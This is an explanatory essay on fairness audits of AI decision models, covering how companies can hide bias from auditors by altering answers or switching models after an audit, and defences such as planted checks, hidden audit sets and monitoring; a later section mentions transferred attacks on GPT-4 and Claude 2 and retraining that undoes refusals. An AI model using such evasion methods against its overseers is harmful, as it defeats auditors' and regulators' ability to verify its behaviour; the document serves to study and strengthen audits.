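Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He has a point, because the regulators in Japan saw the same advertisements as everyone else, whereas Volkswagen's test results were false. By Godinot's definition, then, Meta did not manipulate the answers. But the searches no longer gave a fair sample of the advertisements on Meta's platforms. If the search terms matched 1% of all scam advertisements, Meta could remove those, bring the test result down to zero and leave the other 99% running. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor taken effective measures against them (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta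 in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

### How few answers the company has to change

Suppose a lender's model approves 110 of 200 applicants in group A and 80 of 200 in group B. The approval rates are 55% and 40%, so the lender fails a rule that allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points. If the lender tells the auditor that it would approve another 20 people in group B, that group's reported rate rises to 50%, the reported gap falls to 5 points, and the lender passes.

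Godinot and colleagues prove that it can't manage with fewer. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n, and so moves the gap by 1/n. Each change has the most effect in the smaller group, so the company must make at least

(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

changes, rounded up. With 200 people in each group, two changes hide 0.01 of unfairness and twenty hide 0.10.

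Cheating is even easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to group B, the lender can hide a gap of 0.10 by changing four answers. If the auditor invented the applicants, these changes cost the lender nothing, because it will never have to pay out the loans.

The formula assumes that the company can override any single answer. A company that had to retrain its model to produce the new answers might need more changes. Godinot and colleagues also adapt the formula to a measure that compares approval rates only among people who would repay. This makes the groups being compared smaller, so if half the applicants in each group would repay, ten changes could hide a difference of 0.10. But the lender would have to make all ten changes to answers about people who would repay, and it has to guess who they are.

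### Checking whether the answers are plausible

An auditor who knows something about the correct answers may notice when a company's answers look wrong. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor test both whether the answers are fair and whether a reasonable model could plausibly have produced them. For the second test, the auditor needs labeled data, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, or social media posts that it knows should stay up. It counts how often the company's answers disagree with the labels. Even an honest company's model makes some errors, so the auditor sets a limit, say 15%, and treats a company that exceeds it as dishonest.

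This doesn't work if the company knows the reference data. Suppose the data cover 400 people, and 55% of group A and 40% of group B repaid. The lender can copy those labels, switch 20 people in group B from "refuse" to "approve", and send the result to the auditor. The gap is now 0.05 and the answers differ from only 5% of the labels, so the lender passes both tests without running its model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows the auditor's standard of plausibility can always find answers that are both fair and plausible. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know that the company was unfair before asking anything. The auditor therefore can't rely on public datasets, which are the easiest to get.

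If the auditor keeps the reference data secret, the company has to start from its own model's answers and change as few as possible. Suppose the model disagrees with the labels on 52 of the 400 applicants, or 13%. Changing 20 answers could raise that to 72, or 18%, which is above the limit.

Whether the auditor notices depends on which answers the lender changes. If the lender approves people who clearly would not have repaid, almost every change adds a disagreement. If it approves borderline applicants, about half of whom would have repaid, about ten changes add a disagreement and about ten remove one, so the disagreement rate stays near 13% and the auditor doesn't notice the changes.

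Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also derive the chance that this test catches a company that changes as little as possible. Let x be the distance from the reference labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap, divided by the largest distance from the labels that the auditor accepts. For n queries, the chance is

1 − (1/Wₙ) × [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + x(1 − x²)^((n−1)/2) ]

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(x), and Wₙ is the same integral from 0 to π/2. (The published theorem has a minus sign before the last term, which contradicts the steps of its own proof and can give probabilities above 1.) With 400 queries, the chance is about 20% for x = 0.05 and 74% for x = 0.1. If the reference labels have no gap, x is 0 and the test never catches anyone. Secret data therefore help only when the true outcomes differ between the groups, because only then do equal approval rates look suspicious.

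These figures are probably too optimistic. The theorem treats every set of answers within the auditor's limit as equally likely. With 400 answers, about 98% of those sets lie within 1% of the limit, so the theorem in effect assumes that an honest company already comes close to failing. A lender with an accurate model starts further from the limit and so has more room to cheat.

Experiments in the same paper support this. The researchers trained models to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and others to recognise features such as a smile in celebrity photographs. They then altered the models' answers using four established methods for making models fairer. The alterations could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups, which was often nearly all of the model's unfairness. The models' unaltered answers already disagreed with the labels about 10% to 20% of the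 time.

The researchers also tested whether a larger audit would solve the problem. They set the limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and increased the audit set from 100 cases to 5,000. The unfairness that a company could hide fell to zero for smiles, but not for the other feature they plotted or for either of the employment models. Smiles are easy to recognise, so a good model makes few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Employment is harder to predict, so a dishonest company can hide its changes among the ordinary errors.

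A limit based on the best model would also flag any honest company whose model is slightly worse, but a looser limit would make it easier for dishonest companies to pass.

Even with a well-chosen limit, the auditor can't tell cheating from a real improvement, because the best way to fake fairness on the audit set is to apply a method that honest companies use to repair their models. A lender that starts approving more borderline applicants from group B could send the auditor exactly the same answers as one that tells the auditor it would approve them but still rejects them in practice.

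### Planting questions with known answers

An auditor can test for that difference with planted checks, which are queries whose true answers it already knows, hidden among the others. The best source of these answers is the company's own service. For example, a volunteer applies for a loan as an ordinary customer, and the auditor later includes the same application in the audit. If the lender refused the volunteer but tells the auditor it would approve the application, the auditor knows that the lender's audit answers differ from its real decisions.

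Suppose the company changes m of the n answers in the audit set, and the auditor has planted k checks. Let q be the chance that the company fails to recognise a check. Each check then catches the company with probability qm/n, and Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one does as

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

The lender above changed 20 answers out of 400. If q = 0.8, each check has a 4% chance of catching a changed answer. The chance of catching at least one is 18% with five checks and 87% with 50. The auditor would need 74 checks for a 95% chance.

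Small lies are much harder to catch. If the lender changes only two answers to hide a gap of 0.01, 50 checks have just an 18% chance of catching a changed answer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 750 checks, which is more than the number of queries in the audit.

The formula assumes that the company is as likely to alter its answer to a check as its answer to any other query. An auditor can do better by guessing which answers the company will alter and placing the checks there. The lender refused 120 people in group B but told the auditor it would approve 20 of them. If all five checks are refused applicants from group B, each has a 13% chance of catching the lender (0.8 × 20/120), and together they have a 51% chance. But the lender could also have closed the gap by telling the auditor that it would refuse 20 of the people it approved in group A, and these checks would then catch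 nothing. It is therefore safer to include both refused applicants from group B and approved applicants from group A among the checks.

Godinot and colleagues suggest that crowd workers could also supply the known answers. Their answers would be much weaker evidence, because crowd workers can say only what the right decision is, not what the lender tells its customers. An honest lender whose model is wrong 13% of the time would still fail about six or seven of 50 such checks. The formula treats any mismatch as proof of cheating, so it suits only checks that come from real customers. Even these can mislead if the lender has updated its model since the volunteer applied. The auditor should therefore collect them shortly before the audit, and preferably before announcing it, when the lender has less reason to suspect that a new applicant is a check.

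### Hiding the audit set

All of this cheating relies on the company knowing which answers count. Godinot and colleagues published a protocol in August 2026, called R²esPIR, that keeps this from it:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate cases, for example 2,000 loan applications. Either of them may propose the set, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The company runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which lets the auditor detect any later change to the answers.
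3. The auditor picks 400 of the candidates at random and retrieves their answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor computes the gap on those 400 and compares the planted checks with their known answers.

The third step uses a technique called private information retrieval. Suppose the table contains four answers, (1, 0, 1, 1), and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the request as (0, 0, 1, 0). The company multiplies each answer by the matching number in the request and adds the products, which gives 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, the third answer. The auditor encrypts the request before sending it, using a kind of encryption that lets the company do this arithmetic without being able to read the request or the result. Only the auditor can decrypt the result.

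In the researchers' tests, the retrieval itself took only about a millisecond for a 128 KiB table, which has room for about a million yes/no answers, and 3.6 seconds for an 8 GiB table. These times exclude the preparation, and the company also has to run its model on five times as many cases as in an ordinary audit of 400. But it doesn't have to modify the model, and the design is meant to reveal no more answers to the auditor than an ordinary audit would.

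The auditor wouldn't need to agree on candidates if the company ran its model directly on encrypted queries. Godinot and colleagues consider this a stronger protection, but currently too slow and restrictive for most models.

### How much harder cheating becomes

A company that doesn't know which 400 answers the auditor will retrieve has to alter answers throughout the candidate set. Godinot and colleagues calculate how many. Let n be the size of the smaller group in the audit set, N its size in the candidate set, and 1 − δ the chance of passing that the company wants. It is enough to change

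(gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

answers. The square root is a safety margin, since the random audit set may look less fair than the candidate set as a whole.

With 2,000 candidates and 400 audited cases, both split equally between the groups, and a 95% chance of passing, the margin is 0.21. To hide 0.10, the company would have to change 310 answers instead of 20, according to the formula. That is 15.5% of all the answers instead of 5%, so five planted checks would catch the company 48% of the time instead of 18%.

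Godinot and colleagues conclude that the protocol forces a dishonest company to change many more answers, but their theorem shows only that 310 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing. A company can manage with far fewer.

If the company accepts even odds, it only has to reduce the gap in the candidate set to the tolerance. That takes 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 changes, or 5% of the 2,000 answers. This is the same share as in the ordinary audit, so five checks still catch the company only 18% of the time. Adding candidates hardly helps, because with 20,000 of them the company would need 1,000 changes, which is again 5%.

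With these group sizes, the formula also fails if the tolerance is 0.21 or lower. If the lender with a gap of 0.15 made 310 changes, it would overshoot to a gap of 0.16 in the other direction and fail a rule with a tolerance of 0.05. No number of changes would give it a 95% chance of passing that rule. Even if the two groups had equal approval rates across the candidate set, a random sample of 200 from each would pass only about 74% of the time.

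The table therefore assumes a gap of 0.35 and a very lenient tolerance of 0.25, so the lender again has 0.10 to hide. The "normal approximation" row uses the usual estimate of sampling error, which is more realistic than the worst-case margins in the two rows below it. The upper of those two rows uses a tighter bound from the paper's appendix.

| Audit and the company's aim | Answers changed | Share of answers | Caught by five checks |
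|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, certain to pass | 20 of 400 | 5% | 18% |
| Hidden audit set, even odds of passing | 100 of 2,000 | 5% | 18% |
| Hidden, 95% chance (normal approximation) | 175 of 2,000 | 9% | 30% |
| Hidden, 95% chance (tighter bound) | 288 of 2,000 | 14% | 46% |
| Hidden, 95% chance (main formula) | 310 of 2,000 | 16% | 48% |

The protocol still helps. To get away with cheating, the company must pass the audit without being caught by the checks. In the ordinary audit it is sure to pass, so it succeeds 82% of the time. With a hidden audit set, changing more answers makes the company more likely to pass but also more likely to be caught, and by the same approximation it succeeds about 66% of the time at best. Planting more checks helps more than hiding the audit set. With 50 checks, the company succeeds 13% of the time in the ordinary audit and about 7% of the time with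 a hidden audit set.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on records of credit card customers, on COMPAS, and on HateDay, a collection of posts from one day on Twitter. They assumed each company wanted to hide half of its gap and, under the new protocol, to have an 80% chance of passing. The audit set was half the size of the candidate set, and q was 0.8.

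| Dataset and groups compared | Gap | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit set | Caught by 50 checks, ordinary | Caught by 50 checks, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
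| Credit cards, marital status | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

The researchers point out that the new protocol often roughly doubles the chance of detection, but that doubling comes mostly from an assumption. When the tolerance is smaller than the safety margin, the formula requires a gap below zero, which is impossible, so they instead count the changes needed to remove the gap completely. They write that this happened in some of their settings, but by their formula it happened in all seven. The table therefore compares a company that hides half its gap in an ordinary audit with one that removes its whole gap when the audit set is hidden, so the second company changes twice the share of its answers.

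A company that hid only half its gap in both audits would change the same share of its answers in each, so the checks would catch it equally often, but it would pass the hidden audit only about half the time. For COMPAS and race, the normal approximation suggests that an 80% chance of passing takes about 94 changes rather than 156. Fifty checks would then catch the company about 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% in an ordinary audit.

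In the HateDay row, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, so a few changes were enough to hide it, and 50 checks almost never caught them. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly. They also suggest making the company label the smaller group first, so that it commits to those answers and has to make any later changes in the larger group. With 40 people in one group and 360 in the other, hiding a gap of 0.10 takes four changes in the smaller group but 36 in the larger one. The auditor would have to choose the order carefully, because it could give the company clues about the audit set.

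They call the protocol a proof of concept, and it doesn't prevent one simple form of cheating. The company knows all the candidates, so it can run a fairer model on them and keep the old model for its customers. The digest proves that the answers in the table haven't changed, but it doesn't show which model produced them or which model the company will use after the audit. Cryptographic proofs about the model itself can address part of this problem. Without them, the auditor has to rely on planted checks from real customers.

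## When the model changes after the audit

Suppose the lender answers every query honestly, passes the audit, and then changes its model. It may have a good reason, such as new data on who repays, or it may have trained a fair model for the audit and now want to return to the old one. Either way, the certificate describes a model the lender no longer uses to make decisions.

### A study of a feed that kept changing

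A well-known example comes from academic research. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook, funded by its owner, Meta. They gave a random group of users a news feed in reverse chronological order and compared it with Facebook's algorithmic feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. *Science* published the study in 2023. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said it showed that the company's algorithms have "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to Graham (2024), in *Is big tech harming society?*

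But Meta had altered the feed with 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the measures caused that whole drop, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, not 41% less (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). This calculation is rough because the two periods don't match exactly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

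The feed probably changed more than once during the experiment. Meta withdrew some of its "break glass" measures around the beginning of December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the measures from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, but the full list is still not public.

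Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. It also said it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and stood by Clegg's remarks. The study's independent observer recalled that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and that their conclusions stand.

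That is a fair defence of the experiment, but not of applying its results to other months. Meta also had an obvious reason, unrelated to the study, for making the changes. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knows it is being studied could do the same thing on purpose, since platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms.

### The switching game

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a deliberate switch as a game:

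1. The auditor learns what class of model the company uses, for example linear models, but not which model in that class.
2. The auditor sends queries, records the answers and estimates the gap.
3. The company may then switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers on the audit set.

The company has to keep its answers the same because an auditor who repeated the questions would notice a change. Yan and Zhang also assume that the auditor knows the distribution of applicants and so can calculate any model's gap.

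Let V be the set of models in the class that agree with every recorded answer. To judge whether an audit is manipulation-proof, the auditor finds the largest difference in the gap between any two of these models:

diameter = max |gap(h) − gap(h′)|, for h and h′ in V

The gap is signed here, so the diameter can range from 0 to 2. If the diameter is at most 0.10 and the auditor reports the midpoint of the possible gaps, the reported gap stays within 0.05 of the true gap whichever of these models the company switches to.

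Knowing the model's class can make it easy to guard against later changes. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose credit score, from 300 to 850, reaches some cut-off. There are 552 possible cut-offs, including one that nobody reaches. The auditor asks about a score in the middle and halves the remaining range with each answer, so ten queries are enough to find the cut-off. After that, the lender can't change any decision without leaving the class or contradicting an earlier answer.

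For other classes, an accurate estimate may give no protection. Suppose the lender's class lets it decide on each person separately, and the auditor queries a random 400 of the 800 applicants in group B. The auditor then knows the group's approval rate to within about four percentage points. But if the lender had refused everyone in the group, it could approve the 400 who weren't queried after the audit and raise the rate from 0 to 50%.

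Yan and Zhang work out how many queries a manipulation-proof audit needs if the auditor plays perfectly. Let ε be the error the auditor will accept. Then

Cost(V) = 0 if the diameter is at most 2ε, and otherwise 1 + minₓ max_y Cost(V after answer y to query x)

In other words, the auditor always picks the query whose least helpful answer leaves the least work. No strategy without random choices can guarantee success with fewer queries. If the class H contains |H| models, the cost is at most, up to constant factors, the smaller of

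ln|H| / ε²  and  θ × ln|H| × ln(1/ε)

The left-hand limit comes from random sampling, and the right-hand one from a method that queries only cases on which the remaining models disagree. The disagreement coefficient, θ, is based on all models that differ from a given one on at most a small share of applicants. It is the share of applicants that at least two of these models treat differently, divided by that small share. With cut-offs, models that differ from the lender's on at most 1% of applicants disagree only about the 1% on either side of its cut-off, or 2% in total, so θ is 2. For ε = 0.05 and the 552 cut-offs, the limits are about 2,500 and 38 if the constants are 1.

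Calculating the best strategy is infeasible for large classes of models. Yan and Zhang prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that even closely approximating the number of queries it needs would take too long. They also give a practical randomised method that needs somewhat more queries, but it has to fit many models.

### Models that can fit any answers

The model class matters so much because a flexible one leaves the company almost free to change its model after the audit. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to approve or refuse 1,000 applicants. If the class contains all of them, ln|H| is 693 and the limit for random sampling is about 277,000 queries, far more than the number of applicants.

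Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that for such a class

diameter = 2 − (audited share of group A + audited share of group B)

Suppose each group has 500 applicants and the auditor queries 200 from each, finding 120 approvals in group A and 100 in group B. The estimated gap is 0.10. The lender can then approve the other 300 people in group A and refuse the other 300 in group B, which gives a gap of 420/500 − 100/500 = 0.64. If it does the opposite, the gap is 120/500 − 400/500 = −0.56. The diameter is therefore 0.64 − (−0.56) = 1.2, which matches the formula. To reduce the diameter to 0.10, the auditor would have to query 950 of the 1,000 applicants.

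The formula doesn't depend on the answers or on which people the auditor queries within each group, so no method of choosing queries can beat random sampling that takes the same number from each group as that method does. The number taken from each group does matter. If group A had 900 members and group B had 100, using 100 queries on group B would reduce the diameter from 2 to 1, while using them on group A would reduce it only to 1.89. The same result holds if the auditor doesn't know the class, because every possible model then remains a candidate.

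Real models can't fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues also studied artificial models that memorise a limited number of approvals and refuse everyone else. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and 100 queries, the best possible audit did no better than a random one once the model could memorise more than about 70% of the cases. They argue that large models in current use are similarly flexible, because they can fit any answers on the audit set and still predict well elsewhere.

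The lender's gain from this freedom also depends on how well its model can tell the groups apart. If the model can guess each unaudited applicant's group correctly 90% of the time, the diameter in the example is 0.96 instead of 1.2. With 70% accuracy it is 0.48, and if the model can only guess at random it is zero. A model that receives the group, or closely related data, as an input is therefore more dangerous than its flexibility alone suggests.

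Godinot and colleagues tested 500 combinations of model type and settings on COMPAS, the Adult income dataset and data about students' exams. The models were linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They measured each combination's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. After auditing a random 10% of each dataset, they calculated how much the gap could still change.

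The diameter rose with model capacity on all three datasets. For the most flexible models on the student data and Adult, it came close to the maximum, so the audit had hardly constrained them. Linear models on the two larger datasets had diameters near zero. The settings that predicted best on COMPAS and Adult were also mostly easy to audit, which helps if the company is honest.

A dishonest company could choose more flexible settings. In most cases this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so Godinot and colleagues conclude that companies can evade audits with little loss of accuracy. But that figure compares the most accurate model under each choice of settings. It doesn't include the accuracy the company would lose by switching to a model with a large gap, and that loss could be much greater.

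### How far the gap can grow

Verma and colleagues calculate how much a company with unlimited flexibility can widen an existing gap. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the lender approves 300 in group A and 250 in group B. The gap in approval rates is 0.10. The lender can widen it by approving the 200 people it refused in group A and refusing the 250 it approved in group B. There are therefore N = 450 useful changes, each of which adds 1/500 to the gap.

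Each query can block at most one of these changes, because the lender has to repeat that answer. If the auditor makes B queries (B is the query budget here, not the group), at least N − B changes remain. Each of them adds at least 1/s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group, so

growth in the gap ≥ (N − B) / s_max

With 100 ideally placed queries, the gap can grow by (450 − 100)/500 = 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80. With 400, it can grow by only 0.10, to 0.20. Random queries prevent fewer of the changes that would widen the gap, because many of them fall on people whose decisions the lender had no reason to change.

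| Queries | Possible growth, ideal queries | Possible growth, random queries (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 450 | 0 | 0.50 |

The auditor would need about 890 random queries to limit growth to 0.10. The ideal column assumes that the auditor knows whom the lender approved before asking, and that group A remains the favoured group. All 400 ideal queries go to people refused in group A or approved in group B, so the lender could still refuse everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B, which would produce a gap of 1.00 in the other direction.

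Verma and colleagues describe their bound as exact for groups of equal size, but they define the gap as an absolute value, so a reversal of the gap should count as well as growth. An auditor who must prevent both has to divide the queries between them. The best division allows growth of 0.80 after 100 queries and 0.50 after 400, only slightly better than random sampling. This is consistent with the theorem of Godinot and colleagues, whose diameter covers movement in both directions.

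The ideal queries would also give a very inaccurate estimate of the gap, since everyone in the audit set from group A was refused and everyone from group B was approved. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose audit set must show nearly the right gap. Suppose the auditor makes 200 queries in each group and the audit set has to show group A ahead by at least 0.05. Then at most 190 of the 400 queries can block useful changes, and the gap can still grow by 0.52, compared with 0.54 for random queries. So choosing the queries carefully helps very little if the audit also has to measure fairness accurately.

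### How realistic the worst case is

A lender that used all this freedom would lose a lot of money. After 400 random queries in the example, it would have to change about 270 decisions to widen the gap as far as possible, approving people it expects to default and refusing good customers.

Verma and colleagues also tested ordinary models on the student data, German credit records and COMPAS. For each audit set, they searched for the most biased model that would still repeat the recorded answers. Its gap grew less than their formula predicts, because the formula assumes the company can change any unaudited decision. On COMPAS, logistic regression, a simple linear method, had very little room to change after about 50 queries. They tested neural networks only on the student data. There, their own method of choosing cases left less room for change than random selection did, and its advantage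 was larger for neural networks than for logistic regression. The method picked cases close to the model's decision boundary, and an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions can't easily identify those cases.

Smaller changes are a more realistic danger. The lender needs only 25 changes to widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.15. It can choose them from the roughly 270 that remain after 400 random queries, and it will naturally pick borderline applicants, because changing those decisions costs it little. A sensible company would therefore change its model less than the worst-case bound allows, but the audit may still not prevent it from breaking the rule.

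All these results assume that somebody checks whether the company still gives the same answers after the audit. If nobody queries the model again, the company can switch to any other model. Even if somebody does, the company can store its answers from the audit and return them whenever it recognises a question from the audit. The auditor therefore needs to send the repeat queries through ordinary customer accounts, or have cryptographic proof that the model has not changed.

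### Repeated and continuous audits

Honest companies also break the same-answers rule whenever they update their models. If an update changes a random 1% of decisions, it has a 98% chance of changing at least one of 400 recorded answers. A different answer shows that the model has changed, but not that anyone has cheated.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider the rule too restrictive for this reason. In their scheme, the company tells the auditor which class of models it plans to use next, and the auditor looks for models in that class with the same gap between groups as the present one. A "weak" audit finds one such model and a "strong" audit finds them all. The lender could then change many individual decisions, as long as that gap stayed the same. The scheme suits a company that announces its updates, but it doesn't detect a model switched in secret.

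A new audit with fresh applications deals with both honest updates and secret switches. The lender can prepare its answers to old applications, but not to ones the auditor hasn't chosen yet. The auditor can then go back to ordinary sampling statistics and doesn't need to know the class of model. The result is valid only for the model in use at that moment, so the timing matters. If the lender uses an unfair model for six months of the year, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four unannounced audits at random times will fall in those months (1 − 0.5⁴). The lender could evade a single audit on a known date by switching back to the fair model for the day.

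More frequent audits mean less data for each one. With 1,200 queries per group each year and approval rates near one half, a single audit measures the gap to within about ±0.04. If the queries are split into twelve monthly audits of 100 per group, each audit measures it only to within about ±0.14. Monthly audits would catch a sudden large change quickly but could easily miss a small one.

Sequential testing can save some of those queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares how well the data fit a model within the tolerance and a model outside it, and stops once one fits much better. Suppose the tolerance is a gap of 0.05 in approval rates, and the auditor has seen 60 approvals among 100 people in group A and 30 among 100 in group B. The best-fitting model outside the tolerance makes these results about 640 times as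 likely as the best-fitting model within it, so the auditor could reasonably stop. The test was often inconclusive for models close to the tolerance. It also assumes that the model doesn't change during testing, so an auditor would have to start again with each new version.

A monitor can instead follow the model's real decisions as they happen. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, designed monitors that update an estimate of unfairness, with a margin of error, after every decision. Some of these margins hold at all times simultaneously, while others are tighter but hold only at each time separately. A regulator that wants to act the first time the estimate crosses a limit needs the first kind, because repeated testing with the second kind makes false alarms more likely.

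Fairness monitoring is still uncommon in standard software, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn check a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify checks each period of live data separately and sends an alert if the confidence interval lies outside an allowed range. The paper proposes a monitor that adds up small excesses across several periods.

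For the lender, such a monitor could keep a running total, adding the measured gap minus 0.05 each month and resetting to zero whenever the total became negative. Suppose the alarm goes off at a total of 0.30 and the lender has 100 applicants per group each month. If the true gap rises to 0.10, the alarm comes after about seven months on average, compared with about ten if each month is tested separately. A larger lender would notice much sooner.

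Continuous monitoring also depends on who supplies the decisions. If the lender runs the monitor, it can leave out some applicants, just as it could when choosing records for a single audit. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms, so auditors would know when to look again. A regulator could similarly require the lender to keep a dated record of every model version, and check that record using applications from volunteers. If the same applications start getting different decisions and the record lists no new version, the regulator has good reason to investigate.

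## What access auditors need, and what that access exposes

In most of the audits described so far, the auditor sees only the lender's decisions. Those are enough to estimate the gap between two groups, but not to tell why the gap exists, whether the lender knew about it, or what the model would do with an unusual application that nobody tested. To find that out, the auditor has to see more of the lender's system, and anything the lender shares could leak.

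### What each level of access adds

| The auditor can see | What becomes checkable | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on test cases | Whether approval rates differ, and whether changing one detail changes a decision | The reason for a gap, and rare failures |
| Explanations | Which details the lender gives as its reasons | Whether those are the real reasons |
| Scores and weights | How close each applicant came to approval, what the model calculates from a postcode, and whether a systematic search finds failures | Why the lender built the model this way |
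| Training data and code | Whether group B is scarce in the data, and whether the lender used records it had no right to use | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents and staff | Whether the lender knew of the gap, and what it did about it | Anything that nobody recorded or will admit |

An auditor who has read all the training data may know less about the model's behaviour than one who has only queried it, because the same data can produce many different models, as Cen and Alur point out. Knowing the training procedure has the same limitation, although it can reveal a bad design choice early. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the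 public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking formula could have questioned that weight much sooner, but would have had to study the feed to learn the weight's effect.

Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor needs at least black-box access to the finished model. This access reveals little about how the company built the model, and it lets the auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test still works after the company changes the model's design. The results match the system's behaviour in practice only if the company runs the auditor's queries through the model it uses for customers. Cen and Alur therefore overstate the case when they call the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour, in contrast to the answers of human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences.

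### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

Their main argument is that auditors who can only send queries may miss rare failures, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would move the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two commercial language models from 2023, came from this method, even though the attackers had neither model's weights. The attackers developed them on an openly available model and found that they also worked on the commercial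 ones. This shows that the method is powerful, but also that outsiders can sometimes use it without the company's help.

White-box access also lets an auditor test the parts of a system separately. If a company puts a filter in front of its model to block harmful requests, an auditor who can only send queries tests the two together, and a safe answer doesn't show whether the model alone is safe. Companies also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and an auditor who can retrain the model can test how easily that training is undone. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples undid it almost entirely. A model that passes every test by query may therefore become dangerous if somebody steals it, or if the company lets customers retrain it.

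Other problems lie in the training data and are hard to find by querying the model. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

The most ambitious claim is that examining a model's internals can show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing whether a language model panders to users' politics. Queries can show only that it doesn't pander in the cases tested. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on. In practice, the auditor can try only some classifiers, and a better one might succeed, so the failure of those tried is strong evidence rather than proof. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and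 that nobody has yet analysed large models thoroughly.

Nearly all of their examples concern hidden failures in large models, but the lender's gap is an average over many ordinary cases. Later results suggest that auditors need different access for these two kinds of problem. Hartmann and colleagues' BAFA needed only a model's scores to measure a gap between groups. In language models, a commonly used check missed secrets that Che and colleagues could still extract. A more direct test would give two teams different access to the same model and compare what they found.

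### Deciding how much access to demand

Cen and Alur propose deciding case by case how much access an auditor needs. The auditor first writes down the rule, the presumption to be tested, the acceptable error rates and the assumptions about the model and the population. The auditor then checks whether the available evidence could ever overturn the presumption. If it couldn't, the auditor needs more access. For New York's hiring law, they doubt that an auditor who knows the distribution of applicants needs to do more than query the model, because the law concerns outcomes. A claim that a company has removed someone's data from its model is harder to check and may require knowledge of how the company trained it.

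As with the amount of data, the lender has a reason to give the auditor access only if it bears the burden of proof. A proof may need tens of thousands of the model's answers. If the lender had enough past loan applications, it could then supply those answers easily by letting the auditor run a copy of the model on them.

An auditor can't demand access to everything. California's privacy law states that its section on risk assessments doesn't require a business to divulge trade secrets, and EU data protection law requires that measures be necessary and proportionate. An auditor has a much better case for further access if they can show that queries alone could never answer the audit's question.

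### Explanations as evidence

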